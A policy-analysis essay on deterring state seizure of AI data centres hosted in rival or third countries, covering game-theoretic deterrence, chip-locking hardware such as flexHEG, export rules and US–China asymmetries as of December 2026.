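
### What changes when the relationship continues

Analyzing a single exchange of seizures leaves out time. A's site in B would have earned money for years, so A must weigh that lost future income against what it can gain now. It does this with a discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit received one period from now. If δ is 0.9 and a period is one year, A values a unit received next year at 0.9 units today.

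Suppose that A and B have equal exposure and that each site is worth one unit per period to its owner. A seizes B's site now. B needs one period to respond and then seizes A's site, and neither ever returns the site it seized.

A receives h in this period and in every later one. The total is h + hδ + hδ² and so on, which adds up to h/(1 − δ). From the next period onwards, A also loses the one unit that its own site would have produced. That loss is δ + δ² and so on, or δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as seizure if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which means

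δ ≥ h.

If captured chips retain 90% of their value, A will hold back only if it values the next period at 90% or more of the present one. If they retain 20%, even a very impatient government would hold back. With unequal exposure, A holds back only if δ ≥ h·S_B/S_A. In the example where A has 100 exposed and B has 150, δ would have to be at least 1.35 when h is 0.9. A would not be deterred however patient it was, because δ can't exceed 1 for a government that prefers its gains sooner.

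AI compute has a lower δ because chips age and the hosting relationship may not last. If chips lose 30% of their value in a year, B can take only 70% as much by waiting a year. If there is a 10% chance that the hosting arrangement will end within the year even without a seizure, its future is worth less to A. Leaving aside ordinary impatience, these figures would give a yearly δ of 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. That is easily high enough to deter seizure when h is 0.2, but too low when h is 0.9.

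A faster response can compensate for a high captor value. With the same figures, a response within a month means a δ of about 0.96, which is enough to deter A even when h is 0.9. At that h, B could take roughly twelve weeks to respond and still deter A. In practice B might have only about six weeks, because A's engineers might be able to strip A's own site in B in that time. At h = 0.2, the ageing of the chips alone would give B more than three years, but the six-week limit would still apply.

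Fixed end dates are dangerous. If a treaty between rivals A and B expires on a known day, A can seize B's compute just before then and face little retaliation under the arrangement. B can foresee this and may seize A's compute first. A can foresee that too, so each side has a reason to act earlier still, back towards the start of the treaty. Schelling observed that trust often comes from a continuing relationship, in which cheating once would forfeit a long series of later agreements. An arrangement without an expiry date is therefore safer than one with a deadline, even if neither side likes the other.

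A race to superintelligence could weaken the deterrent. A government that expects someone to win within months has little reason to care what its foreign data centre would have produced three years later, so its discount factor δ would fall steeply just when the temptation to seize was greatest. Quiet cooperation during ordinary years would therefore be poor evidence that the deterrent would hold near the end of such a race.

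### Would the victim really retaliate?

In the model so far, B retaliates automatically, but a real government would first consider what it would gain. Schelling was especially interested in threats that the threatener would have no reason to carry out after they failed to deter, since the harm has already been done and punishment may only add to it.

The economist David D. Friedman recounts a medieval case in *The Hostage Problem*. John Marshal, an English baron, gave King Stephen his young son as security for a promise, then broke the promise. Stephen threatened to hang the boy. According to the traditional story, the father answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to make better sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to kill the boy. The hostage failed as security because the father seemed to value him less than Stephen had assumed, and because Stephen was unwilling to carry out his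 threat.

Few officials would feel that kind of pity for servers, but B might still hold back because it would gain little by seizing them. If each side has 100 units exposed, seizing A's site would bring B 90 units when the captor value, h, is 0.9 and 20 units when it is 0.2. Lowering h makes the punishment hurt A more, but it also gives B less reason to inflict it.

A could take advantage of this. Suppose h is 0.2 and A has just seized B's site, which is worth 20 to A and 100 to B. A offers to return 30% of the site if B leaves A's data centre alone. That is worth 30 to B, which is more than the 20 it would get by seizing A's chips and using them. A gives up only 6, so it would keep a profit of 14 and its own site. If A expects B to accept, the threat of losing its data centre won't deter it from seizing B's site.

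But B can do better by seizing A's site and offering to swap. Each government would then hold a building worth 20 to itself and 100 to the other, so trading back would make each 80 units better off. Seized chips can be useful for bargaining even when the captor can't run them. At h = 0.9, trading back would gain each side only 10 units, and a resentful government might prefer to keep what it had seized.

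The swap depends on the chips still working. If A's staff smashed them as B's police arrived, as Kokotajlo expects Plan A's data centre staff to do, B would have nothing to trade. It would have to retaliate for another reason, such as stopping A from racing ahead or showing other governments that B punishes theft. Those can be good reasons, especially for a country with compute in many places, but they are harder for A to foresee than an obvious profit.

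Schelling's practical remedy was to divide a large threat into small ones. A donor that threatens to end all foreign aid over a minor abuse may not be believed, he argued, but it can plausibly cut a little for each abuse and establish a pattern. Data centres suit this method better than royal hostages because they can be seized in parts. If A took over one hall, B could take over one of A's, and both would still have something to lose. If B could only seize the whole site or do nothing, A might take one rack at a time without ever provoking B to respond. Small steps can also lead to larger ones, so the parties would need to plan for the risk of escalation.

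The parties would also have to agree on what counts as an offence. Schelling warned that vague limits weaken a threat, because once someone has crossed them, both sides will look for excuses to avoid the punishment. For example, a court in A might appoint a new administrator for B's site while A's government insists that the case is an ordinary bankruptcy. A treaty could leave less room for excuses by listing visible acts that count as offences, such as locking out the owner's engineers, replacing the operator, or cutting the power for more than a set number of hours.

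Rivalry makes retaliation more believable but less frightening. With equal exposure of 100 and h at 0.2, B gains 20 by retaliating and A loses 80 from mutual seizure if each cares only about its own compute. If each counts half of the other's losses as its own gain, retaliating is worth 70 to B, and A loses only 40 from mutual seizure. If each cares only about the gap between them, retaliating is worth 120 to B, and A loses nothing from mutual seizure.

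## Making seized compute useless to the state that takes it

A data centre makes a better hostage if only its owner can use it. Suppose police from state B seize a 100-megawatt site that a company from state A runs there. B's gain will depend largely on precautions that the company and its chip supplier took years earlier, because nobody can fit locks to 60,000 chips during the seizure. Some precautions protect the computing power, others protect only the models, and at least one that sounds relevant would barely hinder B.

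### What each measure protects

An expiring licence protects the computing power. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a chip that must regularly receive a signed message, the licence, to keep working. A secure clock or a counter inside the device tracks how long it has run, and the chip stops when the licence runs out. The message can arrive by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection. If B seized the site, A would stop issuing licences and wait for the existing ones to expire. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware, the basic code that runs a device's components, might add this requirement to existing chips, though the chip designers would probably have to help.

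Location checks offer much less protection against seizure. A chip with this kind of lock runs only if a check confirms that it is near a trusted landmark, such as a server at a known address. That hampers smugglers, who have to move chips, but B's police could leave the chips where A's company installed them, and they would pass every check. A could switch off the landmark server, but the check would then be working as a licence.

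The company can protect its model weights by encrypting them and keeping the key on a computer in its home country. That computer would release the key only to chips that prove they are running approved software. After a seizure, the company would withhold the key, and B couldn't read the weights. B could still erase the disks and run its own models on the chips.

A tamper-responding enclosure is a sealed casing with sensors that detect attempts to open it. When the sensors detect an attempt, the device deletes its secret keys, and in some designs it also destroys the chip. The enclosure does not stop B from using the chip without opening it. It protects the licence check and the keys from B, so it adds little if the chip has neither.

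B would also lack the company's engineers, software and spare parts. The chips would keep running at first, but faults would build up. B could force local staff to stay and could strip some racks for parts to repair others. With 830 racks, it could keep making such repairs for quite a while.

### From the first hour to the first year

The table shows what would happen to the site under each measure alone, assuming that B hasn't broken the measure. It is a sketch based on reasoning, not on any real seizure.

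| Measure | First hour | First week | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month licence | Chips run | Chips run | Chips stop within three months |
| One-week licence | Chips run | Chips stop by the end of the week | Chips stay off |
| Location check | Chips run | Chips run | Chips run unless B moves them |
| Encrypted weights, key held in A | Models already loaded may still run | After a restart, B can run only its own models | B can use the chips but not A's models |
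| Tamper-responding enclosure | Chips run | Any chip that B opens loses its keys or stops for good | Unopened chips run |
| Loss of the owner's staff, software and parts | Chips run if local staff stay | Chips run, with more faults | A shrinking number of chips run |

B probably has a working data centre in the first hour after the seizure, whatever A has done. Even encryption doesn't help immediately, because a chip has to decrypt a model to run it, so B might be able to query a model that it can't copy. A's staff could end that by cutting the power, since the chips would then need the key again.

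Over the following weeks, the length of the licence matters most. B would presumably seize the site just after a renewal. The site earns nearly $200 million a month, so a fresh three-month licence would leave B with computing worth nearly $600 million, or about 6% of the site's $10 billion value. A one-week licence would leave it with less than $50 million worth. But Petrie and Aarne warn that very frequent renewals would burden operators.

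After a year, the captor value h depends on whether B has broken the lock and on how much of the site's value is in power and cooling equipment, which the lock doesn't cover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this equipment makes up 30% of the value and the chips 70%. If the lock holds, B can still fill the building with its own chips, so h is 0.3. If B breaks the lock after a year, but ruins a fifth of the chips while learning how, and the rest have lost 30% of their value, it gets 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.39, from the chips and 0.3 from the equipment. Then h is about 0.7, before subtracting the cost of breaking the lock. A lock that lasted only a year would therefore leave deterrence dependent on fairly certain retaliation.

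A can reverse a lapsed licence, unlike the destruction of a chip, so the two governments could still swap their seized sites back. It would therefore be better for cross-hosting to switch chips off by licence and destroy them only if someone opens them.

### The flexHEG proposal

The most detailed design that combines these measures is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which could also enforce the chip-level rulesets discussed earlier. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, part of a series that the British research funder ARIA commissioned. Their main aim is to let rival governments check how each other's chips are used without learning trade secrets. Protection against seizure is secondary, though they suggest that export rules could require a tamper response in case an untrusted jurisdiction seizes the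 chips.

The device's main component is a guarantee processor, a small computer between the AI chip and the outside world. It monitors the data and instructions that pass in and out, encrypts what leaves, signs statements about what the chip has done, and can block work that breaks a set of rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both processors. If someone tampers with it, the device wipes the secrets on both and can also blow many microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. The tamper response is self-contained, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

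The guarantee processor would also need regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months, and would block the AI chip if none arrived. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to approve the rules in those updates. At A's site in B, the update requirement would work as an expiring licence, and the enclosure would stop B's engineers from removing that requirement.

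Petrie and Aarne see the network interface controller, which connects chips to the rest of the cluster, as the most promising place for outsiders to add a guarantee processor. Operators can already swap this component for another manufacturer's, and it carries the traffic between servers that large training runs depend on. Petrie and Aarne estimate very roughly that encrypting an H100's traffic to the wider network would take 0.5% of its computing power, so speed is not the main obstacle.

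A bigger difficulty is that the easiest enclosures to build would only show evidence of tampering, not respond to it, a distinction Petrie and Aarne draw. Evidence is enough to deter a state that hopes to cheat in secret, but not one that seizes the compute openly. Their development plan, which they estimate would cost $10 million to $100 million, aims at tamper-evident enclosures because engineers could adapt seals and cameras from nuclear inspections within one to three years. They leave enclosures that could withstand an openly hostile state to a possible separate project, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be better placed to judge whether that is feasible.

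They wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unlikely. They mention one prototype, which takes detailed measurements of power use, but no published test of a complete device appears to exist as of late 2026. They thought deployment might take two to four years if the parts fitted existing systems easily. If manufacturers had to build flexHEG into new chips, those chips might need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked a tamper-proof module for model weights, which still has to be developed, among the ten most important priorities in AI security.

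Encryption for models in use is further along. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in 2026, encrypts data on every connection among the rack's 72 AI chips and 36 general-purpose processors. That should make it much harder for B to read a model off the cables. B might still be able to get at the model by tampering with the chips themselves. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its earlier system was secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

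### Location tracking and the Chip Security Act

Governments and chip companies have put more effort into tracking chips because they worry about smuggling to China. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its location tool.

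TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as a program on the server that reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest chip generations, it also checks cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool judges location partly from communication delays. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that a chip is within a certain distance.

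Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips but has not said when the requirement takes effect. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has disclosed no penalties. Since the tool only reads data, it could report that a chip had moved but couldn't stop the chip from working. If B seized A's site, B could delete the tool, and by then A would already know something was wrong without a report from Nvidia.

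The US Chip Security Act would require some kind of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was not yet law in early December 2026, but *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. They had not released the final text.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed 42–0 in March was fairly light. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and even periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose a requirement. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the bill did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown.

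The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

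Even a strict version would do little about seizure, because a captured data centre stays in the same place. The most relevant provision may be a minor one that would require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That study could recommend licences or tamper responses, but the companies would not have to adopt them.

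### A captor with unlimited time

Stronger locks would still have to withstand a government that owned the building and could take the devices apart without hurrying. A speaker at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, warned that tamper-evident casings and cryptography have limits when an adversary has unlimited time with the hardware. Petrie and Aarne judge from the public literature that the best enclosures are very hard to defeat, but that states can likely defeat them.

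Four existing devices, from IBM and Private Machines, hold the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody has publicly broken them. But they protect specialised security processors. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, so its enclosure must let heat out without letting tools in. Makers of secure hardware also tend to keep their designs secret, which makes attacks harder. FlexHEG would lose this advantage because its designers would publish the design so that rival governments could trust it.

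B would also have plenty of chips to practise on. It could ruin 1,000 in a laboratory and still have more than 98% of the seized chips left, whereas a thief who broke their only stolen chip would have none.

After that, B's gain would depend on the cost of unlocking each further chip, which Petrie and Aarne say is difficult to estimate. If a specialist team needed a full day per chip, 100 teams would take 600 days to unlock all 60,000, while the hardware aged. At an hour per chip and eight hours a day, they would finish in 75 days. If all the chips shared one secret, B could unlock every chip as soon as it learned that secret, so a sensible design would give each chip its own.

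Model weights are harder to protect than the chips. To use all the chips, B has to unlock each of the 60,000, but it may need only one successful attack to steal a model, because it can copy the weights. If the decryption key never reached the site, physical access doesn't help B much, because it would still have to break the encryption itself. But the site needs the key to any model it runs. A would therefore be wise to keep its most valuable models out of an exposed data centre and to treat chip locks as a way to gain months, which could still matter a lot in a race between AI developers.

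### When a supplier can disable every chip

Even a lock that perfectly protected A's site in B could leave the exchange unequal. Suppose a company in A designs the chips that both countries use, and A's government can make it withhold licences. A could then stop B's chips anywhere, including in B, so it wouldn't need B's site in A as a hostage. B could threaten only A's site in B, and would have little reason to accept those terms. FlexHEG's ban on remote triggers doesn't prevent this, because withholding a licence also disables the chips, only more slowly than a kill switch would.

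Sharing control of the licences is of limited help. If A and B must both sign every licence, A can stop the chips that B has seized, but each can also stop all of the other's chips at home, as with the paired kill switches in Plan A. If one signature is enough, B can license the chips it has just taken. A narrower arrangement would let only the owner sign for the chips at its own exposed site, so A could disable the chips B had seized but none of B's own. B would still have to believe that the supplier had kept no master key. Petrie and Aarne propose making the designs public and scanning randomly chosen chips, which could provide some evidence of that.

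B could also buy its chips elsewhere. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who opposes the Chip Security Act recalls that strict American export rules in 1998 led foreign manufacturers to market satellites with no American parts. He fears the same for AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. That growth may not reflect fear of remote shutdown, since American export controls were already pushing Chinese buyers towards domestic chips. But a government that expected a rival to switch off its data centres would have a reason to change suppliers. If B replaced its chips at the usual rate, A's advantage could fade within a few years of B noticing it.

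### When a broken lock looks like an attack

Locks can also fail by accident. If a faulty clock stopped every chip at B's site in A, B's engineers couldn't immediately tell whether the cause was a software bug, a hacker, a withheld licence or the start of a seizure. If B's government assumed the worst and seized A's site, A would see an attack that it had done nothing to provoke.

Deliberate misuse would be just as hard to identify. A could let B's licences lapse during a trade dispute and blame a technical fault. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare, but they also describe a safeguard that could add a new danger. Guarantee processors from different manufacturers could check one another for back doors, though a single compromised processor might then be able to sabotage the chip.

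Designers could limit the damage from these failures by giving chips a grace period after a missed renewal. Petrie and Aarne also consider a reduced level of performance that nobody could revoke, so that a dispute over licences would slow a data centre without stopping it. But a captor would receive the same concessions. A grace period that gave honest engineers an extra week to trace a fault would also let B run seized chips for an extra week, which would be worth nearly $50 million at A's site.

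## Unequal powers, host countries and political consent

A threat to seize compute restrains two governments equally only if both have about as much to lose. The United States and China, which Plan A would pair, are far from equal. The size of the gap depends on whether analysts count the chips a country hosts, owns or uses.

### Chips hosted, owned and rented

Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States hosted about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China hosted 15%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share at less than 5%. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported a newer estimate based on customs records and production data instead of a list of known clusters. It found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

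China's share is smaller when counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which could change it substantially. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

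Chinese companies also use chips they don't own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many clusters serve customers remotely, so their location doesn't determine who uses them. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that data centres abroad supply about 24% of China's compute. Three-quarters of those data centres are in South-East Asia.

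ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates all the compute Chinese users can reach, including rented and smuggled chips. Two separate methods gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though ChinaTalk trusts the figure only to within an order of magnitude. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million. If the two estimates describe roughly the same date, Chinese users can reach about 16% of the world's AI compute, or three times what Chinese companies own.

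Negotiators would dispute these numbers. Beijing could say that it owns 5% and has little to expose, and Washington could answer that China really has 16%. Rented chips also make it unclear which country is the owner state. Suppose a Chinese company rents American chips in a Malaysian data centre owned by a Singaporean firm. If Malaysia seizes the building, the Singaporean firm loses its property and the Chinese company loses access to the chips. A treaty that counted only property would leave out about a quarter of the compute China depends on.

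### What equal exposure could mean

Even if the two governments agreed on the totals, they could disagree about what equal exposure means. Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 15, close to their shares by location in May 2025. The table shows what each country would have left under three possible rules if both lost all the compute they had exposed.

| Rule | US exposure | Chinese exposure | US compute left | Chinese compute left | US lead afterwards |
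|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 10 (13% of its stock) | 10 (67%) | 65 | 5 | 13 to 1 |
| Equal shares | 30 (40%) | 6 (40%) | 45 | 9 | 5 to 1 |
| Equal remainders | 70 (93%) | 10 (67%) | 5 | 5 | None |

China would be foolish to accept equal amounts, because a collapse would more than double America's relative lead. Equal shares would preserve the 5-to-1 ratio but might tempt China to seize the American compute. If each country seized the other's exposed compute, China would lose 6 units and gain 30 times the captor value h, so it would profit whenever h was above 0.2. In the earlier example where the chip lock held, h was still 0.3, because the captor could fill the building with its own chips. China would then gain a net 3 units, and the United States would lose about 28. China is short of chips, so it might have little to put in the building, but American negotiators would be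 unlikely to want to rely on that.

Equal remainders would ask the United States to expose nearly everything it has, and it is hard to imagine a president signing that.

Under Plan A's rule, each country exposes only what it builds after the deal. This favors the country that was ahead at signing if the deal later collapses. Suppose the two countries start with 75 and 15 units of compute and each adds 1,000. They are then nearly level, at 1,075 to 1,015, but if the deal collapses and both lose the new units, the ratio returns to 5 to 1. A United States that cared mainly about its lead would therefore have a reason to want the deal to collapse.

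Sites with equal power capacity can also differ in computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on Epoch's ownership data, puts China's share of AI compute at around 11% by gigawatts. That is about twice its share by computing power, probably because Chinese-made chips do less work per watt. If a treaty paired a 100-megawatt American site with a 100-megawatt Chinese one, the American side might therefore expose about twice as much computing power.

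The chips would also be worth different amounts to the country that seized them. China wants the best American chips and can't freely buy them, while the United States has little use for Huawei's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is 0.9 for American chips in Chinese hands and 0.2 for Chinese chips in American hands. If each country exposed 10 units and both seized, China would lose a net 1 unit and the United States 8.

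The United States could replace lost compute faster than China. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If both countries' purchases had been growing at that pace and continued on schedule, the United States could replace 10 lost units in five or six weeks, and China in about five months. China would need longer if it had to rely on its own factories.

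The American advantage could disappear in a war over Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so by that measure China would still be worse off. But such a war might be the crisis most likely to provoke a seizure, and neither government could count on replacing the compute it lost.

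### When one side needs its compute less

The United States has more compute than China, but its economy may also depend more on compute. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion, or about 2% of American GDP, on compute clusters in 2026. China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic.

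In an online exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic of Plan A argued that China could join the agreement, trigger the destruction of everyone's compute, and come out ahead because its economy relies less on AI chips. The critic added that American politicians would foresee this and oppose the deal.

Exposing equal amounts of compute doesn't answer the objection. Suppose each lost unit costs the American economy twice as much as it costs China's. If both expose 10 units, mutual destruction costs the United States 20 and China 10. To match the American loss, China would have to expose 20 units, which is more than it has.

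A lost unit would not necessarily hurt the United States more, though. A country with few chips presumably keeps them for its most important work. If each country lost 10 units, the United States would still have 65 of its 75 and could drop its least valuable uses, while China would have only 5 of its 15 and might have to cut into its military or main research programmes. The critic's argument is strongest if AI has spread throughout the American economy while China's economy still depends mostly on manufacturing.

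The AI Futures Project's reply, which defended case-by-case bargaining, doesn't address this argument because the critic spelled it out only later. The critic answered that the danger of an AI takeover is diffuse and uncertain, whereas a deal would create a definite danger that leaders could see. The critic also thought that Beijing might refuse, fearing that an unstable American president would trigger the destruction over something unrelated.

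There are better replies, though none seems to have been published in detail. Chinese factories would lose some of their best customers if the American economy collapsed. The United States could also respond with sanctions or force, so China couldn't assume that the damage would stop at data centres. If AI became as important to both economies as Plan A predicts, China's dependence would grow too.

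The two governments could also adjust exposure every year to keep the expected damage equal. But each would have a reason to exaggerate how much its economy needed each chip, because it could then expose fewer chips. Neither could easily check the other's claim.

Friedman, who criticized Plan A's treatment of host countries, finds a similar conflict over its benefits. China would gain access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would most resist. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Inspectors can confirm compliance, but that gives neither side a reason to accept terms it dislikes.

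### What host countries want

The two rivals would also need somewhere to put the data centres. Malaysia is a recent example of a country hosting compute for both. Large American technology companies have invested there, and about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. In November 2026, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, came under suspicion over smuggled chips. Investors feared that a Malaysian data centre subsidiary of YTL Power depended on Megaspeed, and within days YTL Power had lost an eighth of its market value.

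Malaysia would like to keep both sets of customers. A deputy minister said the country would comply with American rules on data centres that use American chips, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged data centre operators to continue their projects, since the restrictions covered only the most advanced American chips. Cross-hosting would make this balancing much harder, because the host would have to agree in advance to help one customer seize the other's property, or at least not to interfere.

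The Malaysian government also doesn't know what it is hosting. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari told parliament on December 1, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked the United States for a list of buyers. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had just confirmed that in late 2025 it shipped a Malaysian customer the rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips later found in Shanghai. Without a register of chips and their owners, a host in this position couldn't quickly seize a particular country's compute or credibly promise to protect it.

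Hosts might also become targets. Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates and has attacked others in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the region rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Many ordinary policies exclude war. In their model, a long war drops the Emirates from first to sixth among ten countries competing for data centres.

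A site that a treaty deliberately places within a rival's reach would be even harder to insure. The owner's government would probably have to cover any loss, and the host country would want payment for the risk to its territory.

Some hosts would want protection as well as money. Brookings warns that if training clusters became concentrated abroad, the United States might have to make new commitments to defend them. For a small country beside a great power, an American security guarantee might be worth more than the rent. But the guarantee would weaken the deterrent, since China would find it much harder to seize American compute in Mongolia if American troops were guarding the country. Cross-hosting works only if hosts stay weak enough for a rival to overrun, which few governments want.

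Friedman expects third countries to bargain over technology, exemptions and industrial profits as well as security. Their bargaining position would be strong because few places lie within reach of the right rival. A host could demand more after the buildings were finished, when the owner could no longer move them cheaply. It could also refuse to host them, as small countries have often refused foreign bases.

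Gulf governments want more than rent from hosting AI compute. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* describes a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a Saudi company, Humain, that wants more than six gigawatts by 2034. A host that built its own AI industry might come to want the foreign-owned chips for itself.

### More locations, the same owners

A country that hosts a large foreign data centre gets jobs, tax revenue and the ability to cause its owner serious trouble, so supporters could argue that moving data centres abroad would share out some of the power that AI brings. But if Microsoft opened a site in Mongolia, it would still own the chips and decide who could use them. Five American companies would still own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone has roughly a quarter.

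A cross-hosting scheme between the United States and China, the two largest owners of compute, would give a few of their neighbours some leverage as hosts and leave other countries roughly where they were. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have about 5% of global compute in 2031, and that all the other countries outside the United States and China will together have about 11%. Most of these countries are too far from either rival, or too well defended, to be useful for cross-hosting.

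Hosting also doesn't guarantee a say in how the agreement works. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A would start with the United States and China and later add every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. A country that supplies only land and electricity meets neither condition. The critic who raised unequal dependence doubts that the United States or China would ever give other countries a deciding vote.

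Hosts could ask for a share of the computing power instead of cash. That would spread the benefits further, and a host that used the data centre every day would have more to lose from its destruction. But it would also give the host another motive to seize the rest of the computing power.

### The position in December 2026

American policy currently runs against cross-hosting. On November 20, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He objected in particular to Google's plan to invest $15 billion in Finland, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. He admitted that he had not discussed the tax with officials, and no such policy had followed by early December. Trump said he worried that Chinese interests could gain control of American data centres outside the United States, a danger that cross-hosting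 would create deliberately.

A new interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had taken effect the day before. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies remote access to "significant" computing power. The rule also covers companies from other countries under American arms embargoes.

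The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Chinese company's 100-megawatt site in Canada, with 60,000 modern American chips, would be at least eighty times the threshold.

The rule can also reach chips that are already abroad. A foreign data centre needs permission to start renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The bureau is taking comments until January 19, so the details could still change.

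A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-headquartered recipients that meet reporting requirements. The exemption makes building in those countries easier for American companies than for their competitors, yet the president threatens to tax the American companies for doing so. The rule also puts pressure on host countries. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

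The United States can threaten a large part of the compute that China rents abroad without sending police to any data centre. China has no comparable hold over American data centres, but it can restrict exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Its commerce ministry said that the American restrictions violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. China then extended a pause on its curbs on these minerals, as Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports, although it could have retaliated by letting the pause expire. The two countries can already hurt each other through trade without building anything in a third country. This weakens the case for cross-hosting as a general deterrent, although withholding minerals would do little to stop a data centre that was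 already running.

The US and Chinese governments are discussing AI, but published accounts don't show them discussing where to host AI compute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first round of talks in September. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the channel was still not working in mid-November, and senior officials mostly contacted each other directly.

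Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the meeting. Trump also said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for November 27, but neither appears to have published an account of it by early December. The presidents were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Florida.

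Potential hosts are taking sides. In November, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were among nine countries that joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. China said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. Beijing might still accept one of these countries as a host for American compute, but it would have less reason to trust that country with Chinese compute.

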